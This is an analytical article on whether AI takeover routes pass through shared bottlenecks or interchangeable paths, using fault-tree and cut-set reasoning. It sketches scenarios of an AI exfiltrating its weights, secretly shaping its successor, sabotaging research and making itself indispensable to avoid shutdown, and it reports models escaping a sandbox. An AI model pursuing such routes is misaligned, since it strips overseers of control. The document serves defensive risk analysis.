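# Shared bottlenecks or interchangeable routes in AI takeover

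## What an AI takeover route is and what the two views claim

An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims nobody intended, hold decisive power that humans cannot take back. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces this worry to Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined thinking machines that would outstrip human powers and take control, and its modern form to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell in the 2000s and 2010s. No takeover has happened, so claims about how one would unfold rest on argument, invented scenarios and what present systems do in tests and accidents.

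Some researchers think that every AI takeover would have to pass through a few shared steps, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers, and that defenders should concentrate on those steps. Others think that an AI could take over in many ways, so blocking one of them changes little.

### Misaligned AI, weights and agents

"Misaligned" has several meanings in AI research. Some researchers use it for a chatbot that gives rude or unhelpful answers. For discussions of takeover, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* defines a misaligned system as one that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Such a system need not hate humans or be conscious. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the usual explanation of why it might still seek power. More resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action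 help with many aims, so a system may pursue them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They add that this does not show that every capable AI must seek power.

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Weights are data, so they can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model. An agent is a model together with software, often called a harness or scaffold, that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it proposes, such as running a program or sending a message, and feeds the results back to it. This loop lets a model that only produces text do hours of work on a computer.

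The weights and the harness usually sit on different machines, so an agent can escape the restricted environment its developer put it in without its weights being moved. OpenAI's models escaped such an environment in July 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. The breach was serious but fell far short of a takeover.

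Policy documents use the broader term "loss of control" more often than "AI takeover". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that the European wording does not specify whether people could later recover control. They propose sorting cases by severity and persistence, from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily to human extinction.

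A takeover lies at the persistent end of that scale, though it need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as an outcome in which people survive, perhaps in material comfort, but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their taxonomy because they consider it too uncertain. That is reasonable for a scale built on concrete incidents, but it excludes the kind of outcome that much of the argument about routes concerns.

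A route is one complete set of steps that would suffice for a takeover. "The AI hacks a bank" is not a route, because much more would have to happen between the theft and decisive power. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition in a pathway needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest.

### Two stories

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and uses it as an agent on its own projects. Training has left the model with an aim that nobody at the company intended or has noticed.

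In one version of what follows, the model finds a weakness in the company's network, reaches the machines that hold its weights and sends a copy to an outside computer, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The copy takes programming jobs under false names, steals a little money, and uses the proceeds to rent servers. These run more copies, which earn money to rent more servers. By the time investigators find the first copy, others are running in a dozen countries, and some have bought factories and hired people who do not know who employs them. Eventually the copies control so much that no government can dislodge them.

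Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, discussed the first step of this story, a model's escape, in a 2023 essay that *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* quotes at length. His rule of thumb for the near future was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the owners of those machines may be slow or unwilling to help, and backups are so easy to make that the escape is probably irreversible. Leike was much less sure what would happen next. He expected that an escaped model would most likely fall behind newer models and lose influence over time, and that it might settle for an economic niche, perhaps a criminal one, that pays its cloud bills. On his account, escape is dangerous and worth preventing, but it is only one step toward a takeover.

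In the other version, the model stays inside the company that develops it. It does its work well, so the company gives it more, first writing code, then running experiments, then doing much of the training of the next model. It secretly trains that successor to share its own aim. Executives come to rely on its advice, and so do the company's customers, including banks and ministries. After some years, its successors run so much, and people understand so little of how they run it, that nobody could overrule them.

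Some of the arrangements in this second story already exist. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes that models inside AI companies increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors, and cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. The article suggests that a capable model in that position could quietly bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that AI agents coordinating without permission could establish "a lasting rogue foothold inside the AI company". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an AI that protects itself by becoming indispensable to the people who decide whether to shut it down. It also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning to the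 US Senate that humans might lose control by gradually handing it over. None of this shows that the process would end in a takeover. People can reverse delegation as long as they keep the means to do so, and a company that finds sabotage in its code can stop using the model that wrote it.

### The two views

A bottleneck is, roughly, a condition that every takeover route must satisfy. People who believe in shared bottlenecks argue that because an AI is software, any plan it makes requires somewhere to run that its opponents cannot switch off, with enough computing power and money to outmatch them. In their view, at least for systems of about human ability, few routes lead from a developer's data centre to that position, and all of them depend on the same conditions. A defender who can keep the AI from meeting those conditions does not have to guess which plan it will choose.

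On the interchangeable-routes view, an AI could gain decisive power through money, code, persuasion, weapons or official authority, and one capable enough to threaten a takeover would also be able to notice that one route is blocked and try another. Some routes do not require escape, because people may release an AI on purpose or follow its advice until it is in charge. Defenders therefore face many routes, any one of which could be enough, and blocking one leaves the others open.

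Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* gives a good reason for thinking in such lists. In the usual story, a laboratory builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world. Critics rightly object that each added detail makes the whole story less probable. But an objection to this story doesn't count against the others, so refuting it would not refute the danger. In one of Sotala's examples, an AI officially only advises a corporation but runs it in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk a job by going against it. Sotala's argument does not show that an AI blocked on one route could easily switch to another, which the interchangeable-routes view also requires.

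*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a misaligned AI could spread copies of itself through the internet as a computer virus does, or could persuade people to leave it plugged in. Someone who believes in bottlenecks can point out that the AI secures a place to run in either case, while a skeptic can point out that no single safeguard stops both.

The two views disagree about a conditional question: if a misaligned AI were capable enough to attempt a takeover, what would it have to do? Two people can agree completely on the answer even if one puts the chance of serious misalignment at one in a hundred and the other at one in two. On that chance, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it difficult to justify near-certainty on either side, whether that AI systems seeking power for unintended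 aims gravely threaten humanity's future or that they are no threat at all. The answer about routes does affect how much depends on alignment. Leike observed that once a model is able to exfiltrate itself, the developer has to make sure that it does not want to. If other routes are also open, the developer has to rely on alignment in the same way even when the servers are secure.

### Three claims that people run together

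The argument that takeover has a bottleneck, so we should guard it, contains three claims that each need their own support: all routes share a step, defenders can guard that step, and guarding it is enough to prevent takeover.

One workable plan that omits a step is enough to show that not all routes share it. If the story of the AI that stays inside its developer is feasible, then not all routes include self-exfiltration. Someone who believes in bottlenecks can reply by describing the step more broadly, for instance as "the AI keeps running on computers that nobody switches off", which happens in both stories.

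However, describing a step more broadly makes it harder to guard. A company can watch the traffic that leaves its own network, but nobody can watch every computer on which an AI might run, or every meeting in which a manager decides to keep using one. Defenders may therefore be able to guard only steps that belong to some routes, and not the step that all routes most plausibly share.

Perfectly guarding a step that every route shares would prevent a takeover, but real guards sometimes fail. If a guard stops 99 attempts in 100 and an AI makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. These numbers are illustrative, and a defender who catches the first attempt may well prevent the rest. Leike also raised the problem that tighter security means any model that does escape will be more capable, and so more harmful. People may also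 let AI systems out deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that loss of control could follow from decisions to release highly agentic systems.

Public discussion after the attack on Hugging Face showed that the claims are separate. The discussion under *but have the weights left the server* included a demand that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Several readers thought such a copy unlikely, because developers keep weights on separate and better protected machines. Another replied that locating the weights might not be enough, since an agent's harness could leave without them and use stolen credentials to run the model on OpenAI's own servers. Both positions could have been right, because an agent could run the model this way even if the weights were well guarded.

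### What depends on the answer

Developers have to choose what to test their models for, and that choice now has legal implications. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report, and that the European code requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists abilities that researchers already track as precursors, including autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. If every route requires an AI to replicate outside its developer's systems, a model that clearly cannot do so cannot take over for now, and a developer can learn a great deal from one good test. If routes are interchangeable, the developer also needs to test for other abilities, such as whether the model could corrupt its successor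 or win over a minister.

A similar choice arises over where to put defences. Under Leike's rule of thumb, the focus would be the edge of the developer's own servers. Stix and colleagues would instead limit each use of an AI by restricting its setting, the tools and opportunities available to it, and its permissions, which they would keep to the minimum the task requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one still holds when another fails. However, layers help only against routes that cross them. For example, several good barriers around the weights would stop a model from leaving but would not prevent it from staying and giving advice.

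The answer also bears on whether removing a dangerous field of knowledge, such as virology, from a model lowers the risk of takeover. Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as abilities an AI could use to do major damage, and expects there are others. If every serious route needed a biological weapon, a model without the relevant biology would be much safer. But a model could escape and rent servers, or make itself indispensable, without that knowledge. Removing it would leave both of those routes open, even if it kept a human terrorist from getting help with a pathogen.

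## What makes a step a bottleneck

The benefit of closing one route depends on what the remaining routes have in common with it. Engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the early 1960s, first for missiles and spacecraft and later for nuclear power plants, and people who study AI risk have borrowed some of their methods. The word "cut" can be confusing because its meaning in an engineer's diagram of a disaster is nearly the opposite of its meaning in a mathematician's network.

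### "And" models and "or" models

A risk model is conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions to all hold, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions would be enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models existential risk from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all be true. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares models the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with human-level ability in most fields) as a set of conditions, any of which can cause the catastrophe.

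An estimate depends partly on whether the model treats its conditions as a conjunction, where all must hold, or a disjunction, where one is enough. A conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part, and a disjunction can't be less probable than its most probable part. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 12.5% and the chance that at least one holds is 87.5%. Someone who divides a story into many necessary steps will therefore tend to get a small number, and someone who lists many sufficient causes will tend to get a large one, even though the layout alone is not evidence for either.

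An EA Forum post treats both the conjunctive and disjunctive forms as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true or if C is true. The right form can also depend on what the analyst is counting. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues, in what it calls speculation, that the risk from any single AGI project is conjunctive and fairly low, while the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive and therefore higher. As an invented example, suppose that a project ends in disaster only if three independent safeguards all fail, and that each has a 30% chance of failing. The risk from one project is then 2.7%, and the combined risk from ten independent projects is about 24%.

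A bottleneck is a condition that can be factored out of the whole list of routes to takeover. Suppose that an AI could take over by achieving A and B, or by achieving A and C. This model is disjunctive at the top, but "(A and B) or (A and C)" is logically the same as "A and (B or C)", so a defender who prevents A blocks both routes. Because an "or" model can contain a bottleneck in this way, the bottleneck and interchangeable-routes views don't correspond closely to "and" and "or" models.

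### How a fault tree combines them

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how causes combine, through "and" and "or", to produce an undesired event. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, explains how to build one. The analyst puts the undesired event at the top and works backwards, joining each event to the causes below it with a logic gate. Under an AND gate, all of the causes must occur. In one of the handbook's examples, an electrical circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail. Under an OR gate, one cause is enough. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test.

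The handbook's main advice is to "think small", which means listing only the immediate causes of each event before looking for the causes behind them. If no water comes from a faucet, either the faucet is blocked or no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to "the water company has turned off the supply" may be right but has skipped other possibilities.

Analysts can easily make the same mistake with AI takeover. An analyst who writes "the AI escapes" directly under "takeover" has skipped several steps, and the tree will omit the case where an AI gains power while it stays with its developer. A more careful tree might begin with an AND gate with two inputs. The AI must keep running somewhere that nobody can or will switch off, and it must control enough of the economy, the state or the armed forces that nobody can overrule it. An OR gate under the first input would then show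 two routes to it, copies on outside computers and continued use by the developer.

Fault trees have trouble with gradual change. A basic event in a tree either happens or does not, and Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the tree as a snapshot of a system at a given time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an overt takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller connected disruptions build up until they cross critical thresholds. The story of the AI that its developer slowly comes to depend on is partly accumulative. An analyst could still enter "the company can no longer function without the AI" as a yes-or-no event, but would have to choose a date at which it became true, and each small handover before that date would look harmless in the tree. A defender may find it hard to guard a bottleneck that has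 no clear beginning.

### Two opposite meanings of "cut"

Once the tree is complete, the analyst can reduce it to a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), still describes cut sets as combinations of basic events that make the top event true. If the top event is an AI takeover, each minimal cut set is a route to takeover with no unnecessary steps.

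In graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines, a cut is a set of points whose removal blocks every path from a start to a finish. Removing a cut from a network of takeover paths is therefore enough to prevent takeover. The term has a different meaning in a takeover tree, where the events in a minimal cut set are together enough to cause takeover.

The clash arises because engineers usually analyse systems that they want to keep working. The NASA handbook gives an example of a system that could be a set of electronic modules, a set of valves, or part of a corporation's chain of command. A signal enters at A, which passes it to both B and C. Either of these can pass it to D, which passes it to E. If the top event is "no signal reaches E", the minimal cut sets include D alone, A alone, and B and C together. An engineer would see these as three ways for the system to break, while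 a saboteur who wants to keep the signal from E would see them as three ways to succeed.

Defenders against AI takeover can treat the AI's plan as a system they want to break. Huseby and Dahl's *STK3405*, a set of exercises for a University of Oslo course, gives the two simplest cases. In a system of three components in series, all of which must work, each component is by itself a cut set, meaning a set whose failure makes the whole system fail. In a system of four components in parallel, any of which is sufficient, the only minimal cut set contains all four. By the same logic, defenders can stop a plan with three essential steps by blocking any one of them, but if an AI could reach its goal by four separate means, they must block all four.

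A bottleneck is an event that takeover requires, so preventing that event is enough to prevent takeover. It is easy to confuse with a single point of failure, which is a cut set with only one event in it. In a takeover tree, a single point of failure would be one event that is sufficient for takeover, which is the worst case for defenders. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), which deals with control systems in nuclear plants, has analysts search for single points of failure first. It counts some common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once, as single points of failure. Defenders against takeover should worry about these too, because four monitoring systems that look like separate layers of protection could fail together if they all run on copies of the same misaligned model.

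A defender wants to find what fault-tree analysts call a minimal path set, a smallest set of events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not happen. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal logic for fault trees, gives an example with two minimal cut sets, {IW, H3} and {IT, H2}, where the letters stand for basic events. That tree has four minimal path sets: {IW, IT}, {IW, H2}, {H3, IT} and {H3, H2}. The two cut sets have no event in common, so a defender has to prevent one event from each. If they shared an event, preventing it would be enough. A bottleneck is therefore an event that appears in every minimal cut set or, equivalently, one that forms a path set by itself.

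### Menger's theorem and its limits

If takeover routes were paths through a network, we could use a theorem that Karl Menger proved in 1927 to determine when they have a bottleneck. He showed that if no line directly joins the network's start and finish, the smallest number of intermediate points one must remove to block every path equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate point.

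In the NASA signal system, two paths lead from A to E, one through B and D and the other through C and D. Both pass through D, so removing D blocks them both. If someone added a direct line from C to E, the path through B and D would share no intermediate point with the new path through C. A saboteur would then have to remove two points, such as C and D, to block every path.

A bottleneck is a cut of size one. Menger's theorem implies that if a start and a finish are connected and no bottleneck lies between them, at least two of the paths share no intermediate point. This would offer a way to settle the dispute between the two views. Someone who doubts that takeover has a bottleneck would have to produce two routes with no intermediate step in common, and if no such pair existed, there would be a bottleneck.

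The steps in a takeover are usually conditions that an AI has to satisfy together, and Menger's theorem does not hold for sets of conditions. Suppose three routes require {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two routes share a condition, so Menger's equality would imply that defenders can block all three by preventing one condition. But preventing any one condition leaves a route open (preventing a, for example, leaves {b, c}), so defenders have to prevent two.

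Suppose, for illustration, that an AI could obtain decisive power with any two of three resources: a large amount of computing power, a large amount of money, and a position of trust in a powerful government. Every pair of routes then has a resource in common, so someone who compares takeover scenarios two at a time will keep finding shared steps, even though no step is shared by all of the scenarios. Engineers often meet this pattern in systems with backups. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw a system that fails when any two of its three "trains", or parallel chains of equipment, have failed, and they use a special gate so that analysts do not have to write out every pair.

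A set of conditions that blocks every route is called a hitting set, because it contains at least one condition from each route. *Trust a Few* (2026), which studies the assumptions behind protocols, notes that the minimal ways to stop every minimal attack are minimal hitting sets. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every long list of attacks. Checking for a bottleneck is much easier, because it only requires going through the list to see whether any condition appears in every route.

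It is harder to know whether the list is complete. *Trust a Few* derives its attacks from the formal definition of the protocol, using an algorithm that finds them one counterexample at a time. Fault trees and attack trees, their equivalent in computer security, are instead written by an analyst. A takeover tree would have to be written this way too, because nobody has a formal definition of the world. If the description of each condition stays fixed, adding a route to the list can remove a bottleneck but never create one, so a short list will tend to show more bottlenecks than exist.

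For this reason, I would put more weight on an argument from what an AI is than on the fact that every scenario we have thought of includes this step. For example, an AI is software, so it needs a computer to run on even in scenarios nobody has imagined.

A common step can be well worth blocking even if it is not a bottleneck. In the example with three resources, suppose the AI has an independent 20% chance of getting each one. Its chance of getting at least two is 10.4%. If defenders make one resource unobtainable, the AI needs both of the others, and its chance falls by more than half, to 4%.

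### What closing a route is worth

Probabilities show how separate routes differ from routes that share a bottleneck. Suppose that an AI, or several AIs, will try three routes, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27.1%. If defenders close one route completely, this falls to 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19.0%.

Now suppose that the AI must complete a shared stage before it can attempt any of the three routes, and that it has a 20% chance of doing so. If it completes that stage, each route has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance of success overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), or 17.5%, because a failure at the shared stage ends all three attempts. Closing one route lowers that chance to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>), or 15%.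 Halving the chance of completing the shared stage instead lowers it to 8.75%.

| | Three separate routes | Three routes behind a shared stage |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 27.1% | 17.5% |
| One route closed | 19.0% | 15.0% |
| Two routes closed | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Chance of passing the shared stage halved | does not apply | 8.75% |
| Shared stage closed | does not apply | 0% |

Closing one route removes about 30% of the risk when the routes are separate, but only about 14% when they share a stage. So if the bottleneck view is right, an imperfect guard on the shared stage reduces the risk more than closing one route completely. It also reduces the risk more than halving the chance of success on all three routes after the shared stage, which would leave a total risk of about 11.6%.

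The example also shows why it isn't enough to estimate the risk of each route separately. An expert who did so would put each route at 10% in both cases and couldn't tell them apart, because the cases differ in how the routes' chances depend on one another. The NASA handbook tells analysts to write such dependence into the tree, so that an event becomes "B, given that A has occurred".

These figures assume that the AI tries every route. If it makes only one attempt and chooses the best route still open, closing one of three equally good routes leaves the risk at 10%. The figures also assume that the AI gets only one try at the shared stage. If it could retry that stage unnoticed, defenders would have to halve its total chance of passing the stage across all attempts to get the benefit in the table.

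### Functions and means

Whether a step counts as a bottleneck often depends on how one describes it. Every AI takeover requires somewhere for the AI to run, but the AI might use hacked machines, a sympathetic person's data centre or its developer's computers instead of rented servers. "Somewhere to run" is a function, meaning something the AI must achieve, and "rented servers" is one means of achieving it.

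A fault tree represents interchangeable routes with OR gates. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that each input to an OR gate is a more specific restatement of the event above it. For example, "the valve is closed because of human error" restates "the valve is closed". Similarly, "the AI runs on rented servers" is a more specific version of "the AI has somewhere to run". If the general version sits under an AND gate at the top of the tree, it is a bottleneck, while each of the specific versions below it is optional.

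Both views can therefore be right. Someone who believes in bottlenecks may be talking about functions, while someone who believes in interchangeable routes may be talking about means. They could then draw the same tree. They really disagree only if they describe the steps at the same level and still differ about what every route requires.

For defenders, moving up to the more general description has a price, as the following versions of one condition illustrate.

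| Condition | Does every route need it? | What a defender would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The AI runs on some computer | Yes, as long as the AI is software | Every machine that could run it |
| The AI runs on computers its developer does not control | Only if an AI cannot take over from inside its developer | The developer's network and weights, and any other way a copy could get out |
| The AI runs on rented servers | No | The customers of companies that rent out servers |
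| The AI rents servers from one particular company under a false name | No | That company's identity checks |

The first row is as certain as anything in the subject, but hardly anyone could act on it. One company could work on the problem in the last row next week, but an AI that failed there could take another route.

This trade-off is general. If preventing a set of steps would block every route, the set can be turned into a single bottleneck by describing it as "at least one of these". With the routes {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every route includes a or b, so "a or b" is a bottleneck even though neither a nor b is one. But to prevent "a or b", a defender has to prevent both a and b, which is the same work as before. In the extreme case, "the AI acquires enough power to take over" is a step in every route, but it only repeats the definition of takeover.

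A broad description is useful to defenders when one safeguard covers all of the means under it. Suppose an AI could run on rented, stolen or borrowed machines, but all of them needed a scarce kind of chip that stopped working without regular permission from its manufacturer. A safeguard on the chips would cover all three means, so obtaining computing power would be a chokepoint, a bottleneck that defenders can locate and guard. Whether such a shared requirement exists in the real world is a factual question that has to be answered separately for computing power, money and human help.

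The NASA handbook recommends breaking a fault tree down to the level where the best failure data are available, and going further when a decision concerns the smaller parts or when the events are not independent. Nobody has failure data for takeovers, so the right level of detail depends mainly on the decision being made. If a cloud company is deciding whether to tighten its identity checks, the tree has to include rented servers as a separate event, along with the alternatives an AI would have if it could not rent any.

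### Two tests for a proposed bottleneck

**Is the step necessary, or only useful?** A step may appear in every takeover story because storytellers include whatever would help. Money helps with almost any plan, but this doesn't show that a plan without money would fail. To test whether a step is necessary, we can remove it and ask whether the AI could still succeed, perhaps more slowly or at greater risk.

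*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) uses an example about stealing a digital PIN that shows how unnecessary steps can mislead. One action, n, is enough by itself. A cyberattack also works, but it requires two actions, t and p. An attacker who did all three would succeed too, but {n, t, p} is not a minimal attack because it includes more actions than it needs. If an analyst listed only {t, p} and {n, t, p}, t and p would look like bottlenecks because both attacks include them. Removing t and p from the longer attack shows that they aren't, since n still works.

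A step can be one of the causes of a disaster without being a bottleneck. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definitions of causation and finds that belonging to a minimal cut set is sufficient for an event to be a cause, whereas a bottleneck has to belong to all of the minimal cut sets. If an AI took over with the help of stolen money, the theft could count as a cause of the takeover even if the AI would have succeeded without it.

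A step that is useful but not necessary can still be a good target for defenders. Analysts of attack trees calculate the least time, cost or skill that a successful attack requires, and removing a useful step can raise all of these. If an AI had a 10% chance of success on some route with money and a 2% chance without it, keeping it from getting money would remove four-fifths of the risk on that route. The defender would still need to watch the route, because it would remain open.

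The answer also depends on which AI is involved. An AI with roughly human ability might need thousands of copies of itself to outmatch a government, while a far more capable one might need only a few. NASA's analysts have to specify the version of the system, the period and the starting conditions before they build a tree. A claim that some step is necessary for takeover should likewise specify how capable the AI is and what it already controls.

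**Is the step necessary for takeover, or for some narrower outcome?** Stamatelatos and colleagues note that the top event in a fault tree for a crewed launch might be loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and that each would probably give a different tree. They add that analysts have defined the top event wrongly in a surprising number of cases. Sotala similarly writes that the level of AI ability that counts as dangerous depends on how serious a risk one is concerned about.

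Several narrower outcomes are easy to mistake for takeover. Suppose someone showed that an AI could not kill most of humanity within a month unless it had a biological weapon. This would not make biological weapons a bottleneck for takeover, because an AI might hold permanent power over people who were still alive. Similarly, an AI needs a copy somewhere else to survive a shutdown of all its developer's computers, but it might take over without one if nobody tried to shut it down.

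A broader outcome can come about in more ways, so it tends to have fewer bottlenecks. Adding requirements to the outcome can therefore make steps look necessary for takeover when they are not. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) lists six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe, but three of them concern whether the AI uses its power harmfully. An AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity without those three.

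## Taxonomies that list many routes

Kaj Sotala drew up his lists of takeover routes in reply to critics who said that arguments for AI risk depend on a long chain of events. In his 2016 blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, he answered that several pathways could each lead to disaster, so people have to deal with all of them.

Sotala later developed these ideas into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). In its introduction (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024), he compares AI safety to computer security. He argues that people in both fields should look for ways a system could fail, rather than assume that a plausible idea for making it safe will be enough. An analyst who takes this approach lists a route because it might work, so a long list is not evidence that any one route is probable.

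### Sotala's two lists

Sotala's first list contains four ways in which an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In three of them, the AI gains power suddenly. In a hardware overhang, people have built far more computing power than their software can use well, so whoever finds a good enough algorithm can immediately run thousands or millions of AIs. In a speed explosion, intelligent machines design faster machines, then use the added speed to design the next generation in less time. Sotala notes that this can't go much faster than people can build hardware unless machines have taken over most manufacturing. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a smarter AI, which then designs an even smarter one.

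The fourth way is gradual, and no human or AI has to plan it. Companies replace workers with AI because it costs less or does the job better. The remaining jobs need flexibility, which increases the reward for building more flexible AI. Eventually AI systems run large parts of society, and they might not stay docile.

The second post in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes how an AI could become free to act. Sotala is responding to people who expect to keep a dangerous AI "boxed", with strict limits on what it can do. The AI might escape by manipulating someone or by finding a weakness in the security around it. Sotala doesn't treat escape as certain, since a careful designer might use outside safeguards and also give the AI some motivation to stay where it is.

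People might also release an AI on purpose, and Sotala gives four reasons why they would:

- Competition pushes companies to let AI run more of their business. He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch, as a sign of how much risk firms will accept from automated systems when the profits are large.
- Some people may come to think that confining an AI is wrong.
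- Researchers may believe, correctly or not, that their AI is safe.
- Someone who is dying or losing a war may free an AI as a last hope.

Finally, an AI might stay confined and still gain control through its advice, like the corporate adviser in Sotala's earlier example. He also mentions robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust such a robot, they are in a sense carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove the formality of having a human shoot.

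Of these possibilities, release for commercial reasons has the most support from later events. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company uses its model Claude Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, and the model has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company examined. Anthropic gave the model this work because it was useful, and nobody had to be tricked or desperate.

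Sotala calls gaining a decisive advantage one component of a risk scenario, and freedom to act is another. Together his lists form an AND of ORs:

| What the AI needs | Ways to get it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to act | Escape; release by people; control through advice |
| A decisive advantage | Hardware overhang; speed explosion; intelligence explosion; gradual transfer of power |

Taking one entry from each row gives 12 combinations. Every combination includes freedom to act and a decisive advantage, so these two functions are bottlenecks in Sotala's scheme, but none of the seven means of achieving them is. Preventing escape removes four combinations and leaves eight, so he is right that blocking one pathway is not enough. But closing all three ways of becoming free to act would be enough, as would closing all four ways of gaining an advantage, so he overstates the defender's task when he says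 that all of the pathways need attention.

The routes are also less varied than the number 12 suggests. If people gradually hand power to an AI, they have already given it freedom to act, so that entry in the second row can't be paired freely with those in the first. Sotala says his four ways to gain an advantage are not mutually exclusive. A hardware overhang could start a speed explosion, which could feed an intelligence explosion. The three sudden routes might therefore be parts of one event, and a limit on computing power might hinder all of them.

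In the chapter, Sotala adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not to dominate it. Many more AIs count as dangerous under this threshold, but it doesn't add as many takeover routes, because an AI could cause a catastrophe and then lose to the surviving governments. An AI with a major advantage would still need a way to turn it into lasting control, perhaps by threatening to use it.

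### Ways for humanity to fail

The disjunctive example in the EA Forum entry on risk models comes from Nate Soares's 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. Soares thinks most possible futures end in ruin and humanity survives only if many things go right. He wrote the essay because people kept telling him that he seemed to treat catastrophe as a small target that humanity would have to hit. He puts the chance of ruin from misalignment within our lifetimes above 90%, excluding deliberate misuse.

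The things that have to go right include a technical solution to alignment, good decision-making within the team that builds AGI, and worldwide coordination. If humanity needs all of these to survive, failing at any one is enough for ruin. The "or" in Soares's title refers to these different ways of failing. He calls the list a toy model and allows that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

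Soares's alternatives are ways for people to fail, whereas Sotala's are mostly ways for an AI to succeed. "The team building AGI makes bad decisions" helps to explain why a misaligned AI exists and why nobody stopped it from running, but not what the AI does next. Every failure on his list could lead to the same AI carrying out the same plan, with the same bottlenecks. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think an AI has only one workable route to power, as long as they thought that route was easy.

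A reader objected that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. A disagreement about routes would matter to this assumption because, if an AI has to pass through a stage that defenders can guard well, humanity might fail at alignment and still avoid a takeover.

Soares also anticipated the complaint that his conditions are not independent. Multiplying the chances of several successes gives too low a number if the same thing makes all of them likely. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is. He thinks humanity isn't very competent, and cites the US government's early response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing.

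To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose survival requires humanity to succeed at several tasks. There is a 20% chance that humanity is competent enough to succeed at all of them, and otherwise it has an independent 30% chance at each. Its average chance on any one task is then 44%. With five tasks, treating them as independent at 44% each gives a 1.6% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 20.2%. With ten tasks, the independent estimate falls to about 0.03%, while the correct one stays at about 20%. Soares likewise says that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

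### A fault tree for superintelligence

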